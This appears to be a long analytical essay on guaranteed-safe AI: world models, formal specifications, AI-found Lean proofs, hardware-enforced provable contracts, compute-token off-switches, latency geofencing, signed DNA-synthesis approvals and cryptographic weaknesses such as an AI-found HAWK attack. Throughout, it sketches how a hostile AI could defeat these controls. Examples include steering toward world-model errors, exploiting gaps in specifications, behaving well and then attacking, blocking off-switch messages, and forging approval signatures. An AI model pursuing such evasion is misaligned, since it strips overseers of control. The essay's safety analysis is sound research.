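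Time also matters because the world model may be wrong, and the 2024 paper suggests a discount for this. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and ten steps a second, that minimum is 96% over an hour but only 42% over a day. The formula makes sense for random errors, but an intelligent adversary would look for situations in which the model is wrong and steer towards them, so we couldn't estimate ε from how often the model has failed in ordinary use.

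### Hatfield-Dodds's rejoinder

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Parts of reality are also unknown. In a comment on Ammann's replies, he called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be feasible without being vacuous. He added that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

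The remark about monitoring goes too far. A proof can depend on a condition, such as a dry road, that a monitor checks while the car is moving, but the monitor helps only if its emergency response still works when that condition fails. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 46.5 m of clear road and hits black ice just as it needs to brake. The monitor may detect at once that the wheels are slipping, but its emergency response is to brake, which requires the friction the car has just lost. After 46.5 m the car is still moving at about 18 m/s.

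On the main question, the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Ammann says the approach suits areas that scientists understand well and where chaotic behavior doesn't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates talk about closed, well-understood areas when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about advanced AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Another commenter asked for a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and someone suggested that people are safe from manipulation by messages of fewer than N bits, but nobody knows what N is. On present evidence, Hatfield-Dodds is right about open settings, though the braking example already provides a sound bound that isn't vacuous in a closed one.

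Dalrymple and his co-authors argue that a dangerous AI would have to predict the world reliably to carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This isn't very convincing, because an AI could succeed with a model that is right about one plan, while a guarantee needs a model that is right about every plan.

### Recent tests

A power grid is the kind of setting Ammann has in mind. *TwinGridShield* (2026) describes a gate between a language model and the controls of a simulated grid. Before releasing a command, the gate applies it to a copy of the grid's current state, calculates the resulting power flows and checks them against a list of limits. If the command would break a limit, the gate blocks it and alerts a human operator or a certified controller. The result doesn't depend on how harmless the command sounds or who persuaded the AI to issue it.

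The proof assumes that every command passes through the gate, that the equipment carries out only released commands, and that the model predicts the relevant quantities exactly. It doesn't cover incorrect measurements, outdated information about how the grid is connected, or limits that someone forgot to list. Exact prediction is a strong assumption, because the gate uses a standard simplification that ignores, among other things, the energy lost in the lines. A safety margin could replace this assumption. If a line can carry 100 megawatts and the simplified calculation is never wrong by more than 5, the gate can refuse any command that would put the predicted load above 95. Someone would then have to prove that the error never exceeds 5 megawatts on that grid, even under unusual stress.

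The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to test such ideas on a larger scale. Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could run things like energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. ARIA stopped an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for this purpose because, as Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon be able to do the work. ARIA then also dropped the second round of the programme's physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, these were meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chatbot, but rapid progress had disproved the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

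The programme now concentrates on tools for proofs and on cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. Neither of ARIA's reasons for the change was that the physical models had proved useless, so it doesn't confirm the critics' view, but it did remove the experiment most likely to prove them wrong. The first-round projects are continuing. One, on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes, and its team is now working with companies on applications. ARIA doesn't report that any of these projects has put an AI in charge of a physical system with a proven guarantee. Its *Funded projects* page still lists the theory teams' goal of creating a language in which people could soundly over-approximate a wide range of application areas.

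Cybersecurity is an easier target because software follows exact rules, at least while the chip works as designed. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American military programme whose verified software withstood expert attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. The result is impressive, but it resembles the Perseverance case because it concerned whether attackers could break in, not whether the helicopter could crash. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

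### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are probably the most thoroughly tested case of AI controlling a dangerous machine in public, and the evidence for their safety is statistical. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

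Waymo's own figures are larger. In Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that data on driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Even so, two separate analyses show that the cars crash far less often.

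Achieving this didn't require a sound model of pedestrians. The 185 crashes, some of which other people caused, also show that the cars have no proof that they can't hurt anyone. For a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver, the statistics are much more useful than a proof that holds only at walking pace.

They are less useful against an adversary. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that a good record may stop being a guide if people start to drive more aggressively around driverless cars. A hostile AI could change its behaviour far more abruptly. It could drive perfectly for 271 million miles and then accelerate into a crowd, and nothing in its record would reveal this beforehand. A separate braking program would still limit what the AI could do, but only if the program recognised the people in front of the car. Recognising them depends on cameras and usually on another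 neural network, for which engineers again have test results but no proof.

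## Writing the specification and finding the proof

To prove that a car brakes for people, someone first has to define mathematically what counts as a person in a camera image. Nobody knows how to do this even for a dog. A commenter on the 2023 proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro asked for a function that takes the roughly three million numbers in a 1,024 by 1,024 colour image and returns the true probability that it shows a dog. The commenter said the best anyone can do is train a neural network on pictures of dogs and treat its output as the definition. A proof based on that definition would show only that a system agrees with the network.

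Even with a perfect world model, a guarantee still needs a specification that captures the harm and a proof that the system meets it. In 2024, both looked very hard to produce. AI has since made proofs much easier to find but has helped less with specifications.

### Exact and inexact properties

Some safety properties are easy to state. Suppose a machine has two motors that must never run in opposite directions. If a and b are +1, 0 or −1 depending on which way each motor turns, if at all, the specification is that ab ≥ 0 at all times. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is also quite easy to specify that no one can get into a computer without valid credentials. Companies already prove properties of this kind. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. According to its website, Amazon's cloud division uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about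 who may access what. Engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar and then test the production code against that model.

These properties concern only the system itself, whereas "no one is deceived" also concerns what other people believe. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context, so requiring every output to be true would not be enough to prevent deception.

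"Nothing elsewhere is broken" is hard to specify even if no people are involved. A commenter on Dickson's post imagined a program that sends a series of valid requests to a database server on the internet. Together, the requests trigger an undiscovered fault in the server's old version of MySQL, 5.1.32. To rule this out, the proof checker would need the full code of every system that the program might contact. The specification could instead forbid the program from affecting anything outside itself, but then the program would be of little use. The commenter added that software is the easy case because, unlike biology, it follows exact rules.

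Omohundro's approach is to protect the server. "No sequence of requests gives anyone data they have no permission to see" is an exact statement about one machine. If the server's owner proves it, preventing data theft from that server doesn't require proving anything about the programs that contact it. This works well for software, but it protects only servers whose owners have completed such proofs. Omohundro expects a dangerous period in which older systems remain vulnerable, and he doubts that society will replace systems such as power grid controllers until a disaster forces it to. The approach also doesn't extend to persuasion, because nobody can redesign people to withstand every possible message.

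### Young's inequality

Young uses information theory to argue that no specification of harm can be complete. Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful, treated as a random variable, and let S be the specification. The entropy H(O) measures in bits how uncertain we are about O before we read the specification, and the mutual information I(O;S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. According to Young, whenever H(O) is above zero,

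I(O;S) < H(O).

In other words, some uncertainty about harm always remains. Young derives this from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source, and from the "externality" of harm. But the theorem alone proves only ≤. If a specification matched harm exactly, the two sides would be equal, however uncertain we were beforehand. The strict inequality therefore depends on externality, which seems to mean that no set of rules fully captures what harm is. That is plausible, but it is also what the argument was supposed to show, so the inequality gives little new reason to believe it.

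An incomplete specification can also be perfectly safe. Suppose 10 of 100 possible actions are harmful, and a cautious specification forbids 50 actions, including all 10 harmful ones. For an action picked at random, the uncertainty about whether it is harmful, H(O), is 0.47 bits. The specification supplies 0.11 of those bits, or 23%. A second specification forbids 9 of the harmful actions and nothing else, and it supplies 0.39 bits, or 83%. Young proposes this ratio, I(O;S)/H(O), as a measure of how well a system is aligned. But the specification with the higher score permits one harmful action, which a hostile AI would choose. A worst-case guarantee requires forbidding every harmful action, even if some harmless ones are forbidden too and the system becomes less useful.

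### Coarse rules

Omohundro agrees that refined rules are hard to specify, but he believes that coarse ones are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. He proposes a standard list of requirements that every program must provably satisfy, including no buffer overflows (writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it), no infinite loops and no exposure of private information. Robots, cars and planes should not crash into things or harm people. For the most dangerous equipment, he would start with digital versions of rules that people already follow, such as those for biohazard laboratories.

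The rules about memory are exact, but a rule against harming people is hard to state exactly, just as a dog is hard to define. Coarse rules work best when the harm can only happen through one device and refusing too often causes few problems. For example, a missile launch system can refuse nearly every command and still do its job, while an email program that did so would be unusable.

Rules borrowed from human practice may also be too weak. Omohundro suggests writing engineers' rules for bridges in Lean, so that anyone could check that a design follows them without trusting the designer. A critic replied that such rules work because the people who apply them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still build in a fault. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. A proof that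 a hostile AI's bridge follows today's rules would therefore not guarantee that the bridge is safe.

### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that provable safety is "the only path" to controllable general AI. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that if a statement is true in every situation, real or imaginary, in which a set of axioms holds, then it can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

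However, whether a proof exists depends on the axioms. Suppose the axioms for a lift describe its doors and motor but not its cable. Then "the lift never falls" has no proof, because the axioms also hold in a situation where the cable snaps. The theorem guarantees that there is such a situation, but it may be impossible in reality, because the real cable may be strong enough to hold no matter what anyone does inside the lift. In that case the lift is safe but the axioms are too weak to prove it, and an engineer can strengthen them by testing the cable.

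Tegmark and Omohundro partly avoid this problem by pointing out that computers have finitely many states. If the axioms fully describe the computer, one could in principle prove any true safety property by checking every state. But a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible states, so nobody could write out such a proof. Shorter proofs often exist. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. According to another commenter on Dickson's post, engineers reported in 2023 that they had proved such a circuit correct in 7.5 hours by splitting the problem into parts. But no theorem guarantees that every safe system has a proof of manageable length.

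Even if a way to violate a property exists, it doesn't always help an attacker. For example, anyone who guessed the 256-bit key protecting a computer could get in. At Landauer's minimum, erasing just one bit for each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys would take 3 × 10⁵⁶ J, the Sun's entire output for more than 10²² years. A reversible computer would not need that energy but would still have to try an enormous number of keys. A much faster mathematical attack might exist, and for most such systems nobody has proved that it doesn't. Omohundro notes that cryptographers deal with this by adding an axiom that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. If the axiom is false, many systems with security proofs may be insecure. He mentions a kind of cryptography that doesn't need this assumption but is less convenient.

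Tegmark and Omohundro grant that infrastructure could in theory be safe without anyone having an explicit proof. Their better argument is that people would then have no guarantee of its safety. That is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't mean that every system without one is open to attack.

### A theorem about safe and trusted systems

Another result based on Gödel's work appears to count against provable safety. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They revised the paper for FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing, and changed "safe" to "accurate" and "artificial general intelligence" to "human-level reasoning". The definitions in the new version, Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, are as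 follows:

- A system is accurate if, for every instance of a task, it either answers correctly or abstains.
- A group of people trusts the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- The system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that checks whether programs always finish. Let G be a program that queries A about G itself. If A outputs that G always finishes, G enters an endless loop. Otherwise G stops at once. An accurate A can never output that G always finishes, because G would then loop forever. G therefore stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning to prove that G finishes, but A can never output that conclusion.

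The 2026 version extends the result to whether a program ever enters one of a list of harmful states. It also covers systems that give probabilities that may be off by up to 0.25. For every such system that always finishes running, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99% but on which the system always abstains.

The new wording is an improvement, because a system that never says anything false can still do great harm. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their results concern the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A gate that runs only programs with a safety proof doesn't need human-level reasoning in their sense, because it can reject G, which has no practical use. Omohundro answers similar objections by saying that engineers can design the programs they use to be easy to verify, so they don't have to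 verify every possible program.

### Why checking is easier than finding

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. A checker goes through the list once, but someone looking for a proof has to choose what to write on each line. With 10 plausible choices for each of 100 lines, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible lists, though checking any one of them takes only 100 steps. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for the proof system MetaMath that is only 300 lines of code. They also explain how a good guess speeds up the search. Someone who correctly guesses line 50 can search for the two halves separately, among 2 × 10⁵⁰ possibilities in all.

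As with barrier certificates, people can therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, provided they trust the checker and the statement it checks. This also answers another of Young's arguments. Young proved that a simplified version of the task in which an AI verifies its own understanding of its instructions is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But checking a solution to such a problem is quick, so the AI can do the searching, and the gate stays closed if it finds nothing.

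### What AI provers have done since 2024

Dickson's fourth objection was that AI would help too late. He accepted in 2024 that AI would probably get better at proving theorems, but he thought it would greatly help to verify safety against serious AI threats only once it was superintelligent, if at all. Omohundro replied that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026.

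On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

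Understanding the proof takes much longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a working guide, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 hypotheses it did not prove outright. Mathematicians could thus be sure of the result before they could follow the argument. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to be able to do the same with designs from a superintelligent AI.

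The proof checker can have faults, and Lean had one that could have let a false proof through. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these come with a proof, relative to standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify a paper. In a preface, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes that he probably wouldn't have believed this in 2024.

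Results for software are more mixed. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan and Kan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 proved every lemma (intermediate statement) it was given about verified software, including all 318 in a collection where earlier AI provers had proved only about one in eight. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the harder task of writing both the code and the proofs for whole software projects. The best agent fully succeeded on 27 of 43 projects, and 10 were not solved by any agent. On the hardest projects, the agents tried to prove each property separately instead of first building up lemmas they could reuse.

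Dickson was too pessimistic about how soon AI could help with proofs, but he had also said that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in building the model and writing the specification.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A checked proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. A natural-looking version in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Xena also reports that OpenAI published Lean code for 290 mathematical results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed the checker might easily have assumed so.

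Mathematicians have some protection against such mistakes, because a misstated theorem is often false and then nobody can prove it. The statement of one theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI wrote. According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. This kind of evidence is much weaker for safety specifications, because a common mistake is to require too little, which makes the proof easier.

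*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) studied this problem with 500 real software faults. In one of them, a plotting program cut off part of a graph. A specification that required only that every point lie inside the axes would accept a program that always drew the axes a million times too long, shrinking the graph to a dot. The correct specification also requires each edge of the plotted area to touch an outermost point.

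Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85% of the faults with no formal specification and 95% when the researchers supplied a correct one. When it had to write its own, it did no better than with none, and only 56% of its specifications passed the researchers' audit. Most of the specifications that failed constrained only part of the required behavior, and a hostile AI would look for such gaps. Ma and colleagues also point out that no formal guarantee can show that a specification matches what someone meant by a sentence in ordinary language.

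The Riemann hypothesis was easier to specify than harm would be, because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and no library contains a vetted definition of harm.

### Physics and engineering in Lean

In 2024 Omohundro expected AI to quickly turn all scientific and engineering knowledge into formal statements. Mathlib was then only beginning to include physics, and he pointed to a group formalizing parts of chemical physics. Progress since then has been most visible in mathematics and software. Even in pure mathematics the libraries have large gaps. According to Xena, just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn that formalizing everything as quickly as possible would probably do lasting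 damage if done poorly. Poor definitions would probably be even more dangerous in an engineering library, because people would rely on them to build machines.

The most impressive result close to physics concerns the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had solved the prize problem about these equations, and it had formulated its results fully in Lean. This shows that AI can prove very difficult facts about a dynamical model, but it doesn't show how closely the water in a particular pipe follows that model.

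A commenter on Dickson's post argued that formal verification is a mature technology, citing ACAS X, a collision-warning system for aircraft. Researchers published a formal verification of ACAS X in 2015 without using Lean. Someone who had read their paper replied that the verification covers only part of the problem and assumes that the planes respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical faults. The researchers used simulations to analyse many of the issues the formal method had uncovered.

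Engineering models also depend on measured numbers. Omohundro mentions a mechanical design handbook full of equations and tables, such as tables of the loads at which ball bearings wear out. An AI could copy such a table into Lean in seconds, but a Lean proof can't show whether the bearings in a particular crane match it.

### How far AI helps with specifications and models

Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to write the specifications with AI assistance. One commenter described how leaving the job to AI could go wrong. In the commenter's example, someone asks for a guarantee that no one can fly a plane into a building. One AI turns this sentence into mathematics, and a second AI writes the flight software and proves that it meets the specification. The checker catches the second AI's mistakes, but it can't catch mistakes in the first AI's translation, and neither will any human if the specification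 is long enough.

AI can write better specifications when it has something to compare them with. To build their set of 500 problems, Ma and colleagues had AI write a specification for each one, this time with access to the correct repair and the tests. Other AI systems then attacked each specification, for example by writing faulty programs that satisfied it. In the study by Ye and colleagues, AI agents could submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet, and this exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. These methods should help with properties like secure logins, where people can recognise a wrong answer. They help less with "no one is deceived", because people may not know that they have been deceived.

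Similar methods can improve models. A repaired program often calls older functions that nobody has verified, so Ma and colleagues had an AI describe each of these with an axiom. They then ran the real function on many inputs and sent the axiom back for revision if any result violated it. Running software thousands of times takes little effort. An AI could as easily propose an axiom about how well a brake grips on a wet road, but testing it requires a real car, a wet road and replacement tyres as the old ones wear out.

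## Hardware that refuses forbidden actions

Tegmark and Omohundro get from physical law to rules about particular actions through hardware. People write the rule, and engineers then try to build a device that physically can't act until a check has succeeded. For example, no conservation law distinguishes an order for 10 mg of a drug from an order for 90 mg, but a manufacturer can build an infusion pump that gives 10 mg on anyone's order and 90 mg only with a doctor's approval.

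### A provable contract, step by step

The part that does the checking is a provable contract: secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it lets a device act. Tegmark and Omohundro describe it as a generalization of the "smart contract", a program on a blockchain that completes a transaction only under agreed conditions. In the pump it could work like this:

1. The hospital's computer sends a request for 90 mg over one hour for a particular patient.
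2. With the request it sends evidence that the rule allows this dose. The evidence can be a formal proof, for example that the dose is within the limit for the patient's weight, or a digital signature from an authorized doctor.
3. A secure chip in the pump checks the evidence. It also checks that the request carries a number that nobody has used before. Otherwise someone could record Monday's approval and send it again on Tuesday.
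4. If the check succeeds, the chip connects the motor to its power supply for just long enough to deliver 90 mg. If the check fails, the motor gets no power.
5. If sensors detect tampering, such as unusual heat, radiation or pressure, the chip erases its secret keys. This is zeroization. Without the keys the chip can't produce the signal that the motor's switch requires, so the pump stays off.

Step 4 relies on physical law, because a motor without power can't push a syringe. As with the drone, this assumes that no energy comes in from elsewhere. A bag of fluid hanging a metre above the patient can drain through the tube by gravity alone, so a pump fed from a bag also needs a clamp that a spring holds shut when the power is off.

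Zeroization can itself cause harm. A pump that erases its keys when dropped stops in the middle of a treatment, and an attacker who can't force an overdose could still disable every pump on the ward. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this risk. They also suggest a physical counterpart for some laboratories, in which the equipment destroys dangerous chemicals or biological material when it detects an intruder. That makes sense for a freezer full of viruses, because losing the samples harms nobody. The method suits devices that are safe when they do nothing, such as a DNA synthesizer, but not an aircraft in flight.

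Companies already sell chips with some of these features. Tegmark and Omohundro mention Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's Software Guard Extensions, which both protect secret data in a separate part of the processor. A commenter on Dickson's post said that such enclaves are probably good enough because their owners are unlikely to face a truly determined adversary. That reason does not apply to defending against a hostile superintelligence.

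### Chips that need permission to run

Tegmark and Omohundro would build the same kind of check into AI chips, which would need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running. They credit the idea to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Suppose each token is a signed message that lets one particular chip perform 10²⁰ sixteen-bit operations. A Rubin processor, at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, uses up a token in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours, and then stops unless it has another. A regulator could give a million tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its chips. The project could then perform at most

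10⁶ × 10²⁰ = 10²⁶ operations.

A power cap allows more computation as chips become more efficient, but this limit stays the same because it counts the operations directly.

If the tokens also expire quickly, the regulator can shut down every system that depends on them by issuing no more. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to bacteria that biologists have bred to need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape from the laboratory. An AI could defeat an ordinary remote off switch by blocking the message that tells it to stop, but blocking its own tokens would only make it stop sooner.

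However, anyone who disrupts the supply of tokens can also shut down systems that people rely on. Tokens that last longer make this less likely, but they give a hostile AI more time. With the tokens above, it could keep working for up to seven hours after the regulator decided to stop it.

They also propose software with a built-in expiry date, which requires a clock in the hardware. An ordinary quartz clock may be wrong by ten minutes after a year, which hardly matters here. But if an attacker can feed the chip a false time signal at a fiftieth of the normal speed, a one-week licence lasts almost a year. The clock therefore has to be inside the protected part of the chip.

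Satellite signals are easy to fake, so recent proposals for geofenced chips measure delay instead. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after a time t shows that the chip is no farther away than

d = ct/2,

where c is the speed of light. A reply to a server in Singapore after 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply and make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

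This is probably the proposal's best use of a physical law, because both the law and the rule concern distance. The bound is less useful near a border, since the area within 300 km of Hanoi includes part of China. It also applies only to the device that signs the reply. If a smuggler extracts the chip's secret key, a cheap computer in Singapore can answer the server while the chip works in Shenzhen.

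### The DNA synthesizer

A DNA synthesizer builds DNA from four chemical bases, A, C, G and T, in whatever order its user enters. Omohundro points out that anyone can buy one for a few thousand dollars, without any restriction on what it makes. Most sequences are useful or at least harmless, but some encode dangerous viruses.

A strand of 200 bases has 4²⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, possible sequences, and the machine uses almost the same energy to make any of them. Suppose it draws 300 W and takes four minutes to add each base. It then uses 72,000 J per base and 14.4 million joules for the strand. The chemical reactions for the four bases differ slightly in energy. But even if the difference were 10⁻¹⁹ J per molecule and the machine made 6 × 10¹⁴ copies at once, it would come to only 0.00006 J per base, about a billionth of what the machine uses. Measuring the energy perfectly wouldn't show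 whether a strand was harmful, because the difference depends on chemistry and not on what the strand would do to a person. A harmful sequence can contain the same bases as a harmless one, in a different order.

The machine therefore needs a rule about sequences. Dickson assumed that the machine would have to prove each sequence harmless, which he argued would require simulating human bodies. He had some grounds for this reading, because Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI would not synthesize biochemical designs unless the designs were provably safe for humans.

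Omohundro has since answered that they never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. He assumes a list of allowed sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up, and the machine only has to refuse everything else. The board could also sign each sequence it approves, so that the machine needs to check only the signature. This takes a fraction of a second and requires no biology, so it avoids Dickson's objection. The complete argument for safety now has two steps:

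- If the machine makes a sequence, the board has signed it.
- If the board has signed a sequence, it is harmless.

A proof about the machine can establish only that it makes no unsigned sequences. Whether the signed sequences are harmless depends on the board's judgement. If the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it without violating the guarantee.

The board therefore faces Dickson's difficulties. Its members can't simulate a human body either, but they can reject anything doubtful, as biosafety committees do today. They would also have to consider what someone could assemble from several approved sequences. A list of permitted sequences is much safer than a list of forbidden ones, because an AI could design a new pathogen that isn't on the forbidden list. Even a billion permitted sequences would be a tiny fraction of the 10¹²⁰ possible ones.

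But a short list also blocks useful research. Hatfield-Dodds once asked advocates of formal proofs to specify safety rules for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes but not the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher. With a signing board, nobody has to write such a specification, but the board has to decide the same hard cases one by one. If thousands of requests arrive each day, the board will probably rely on screening software, and any gaps in that software will become gaps in the list.

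An attacker can also bribe or blackmail the board. The machine could require signatures from three of its five members, so corrupting one would not be enough. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose "provable meta-contracts", which would control how people can change the rules, for example by requiring a fixed voting procedure. These measures make the board harder to subvert, but they don't improve its knowledge of biology. Still, a machine that makes only what a careful board has approved would be much safer than one that makes anything.

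### Law, engineering and computation

The statement that the synthesizer makes only signed sequences rests on premises of very different kinds:

| Premise | Kind | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps without a source of energy don't move chemicals | Physical law | Nothing known, but someone could turn the pumps by hand |
| Only the checking chip can switch on the pumps | Engineering fact | An extra wire |
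| The chip erases its keys before anyone can read them | Engineering fact | A kind of attack that the sensors miss |
| Nobody can work out the board's signing key from public information | Computational assumption | A faster method of calculation |

Engineers can inspect wires and test sensors, although it is hard to be sure that a finished device matches its design. No inspection of the machine can confirm the computational assumption that a problem takes too long to solve, because someone may later find a faster method, or may have already found one and kept it secret.

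A simplified scheme for approving a single sequence depends on such an assumption. The board picks a large random number x, keeps it secret, and calculates y = f(x). The manufacturer stores y in the machine. To approve the sequence, the board reveals x, and the machine checks that f(x) = y. The scheme is secure only if f is hard to invert, because anyone who could find a suitable x from y could approve the sequence without the board. Cryptographers assume without proof that such functions exist.

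Signature schemes used in practice let the signer approve many messages with one key, and the most common ones rely on narrower assumptions. Omohundro calls these assumptions "much dicier" and cites the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. A large quantum computer could factor them quickly, so the American standards agency NIST has been choosing replacement schemes that should withstand quantum computers.

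### The attack on HAWK

One of the candidates, a signature scheme called HAWK, had survived two years of expert review when an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a serious weakness in it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that this took about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

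HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its security depends on the difficulty of working out how two differently presented lattices match up. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but they didn't know whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Claude found such a symmetry, though at one point an AI agent dismissed the idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work.

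For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, recovery would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the length of the keys would restore the intended security but remove much of HAWK's appeal.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack harmed no one, and such reviews are meant to find weaknesses. But suppose the DNA synthesizer had relied on HAWK-256. An attacker could have calculated the board's secret key in minutes and signed any sequence. The machine would still have followed its rule, with no seal broken and no law of physics violated. The proof would also have remained valid, because it rested on the assumption that nobody can calculate the key.

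This doesn't mean that all cryptography is about to fail. Anthropic also reports an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, in a weakened form that has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it would require the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, and it doesn't affect the full cipher. AES has been in use since 2001 and has had far more scrutiny than HAWK. Human researchers have also broken new schemes without such help, including SIKE, another candidate for the NIST standards, which could be broken in an hour on a laptop.

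Engineers can hedge against such discoveries by requiring two signatures from schemes based on unrelated mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. They can also send devices a new scheme when an old one looks weak. However, secure devices accept any update with a valid signature, so an attacker who has already broken the old scheme could sign a malicious update. The second scheme therefore has to protect updates as well.

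### Security against unlimited computing power

Some methods need no computational assumption. Cryptographers call them information-theoretically secure, because an attacker lacks the information needed to break them and can't make up for that by calculating. A simple method of this kind could replace the board's signature.

The board and the machine share two secret random numbers, a and b, each smaller than a prime number p. To approve a sequence, the board writes it as a number m and calculates a tag

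t = am + b (mod p),

where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The machine does the same calculation and accepts the sequence if the tags agree.

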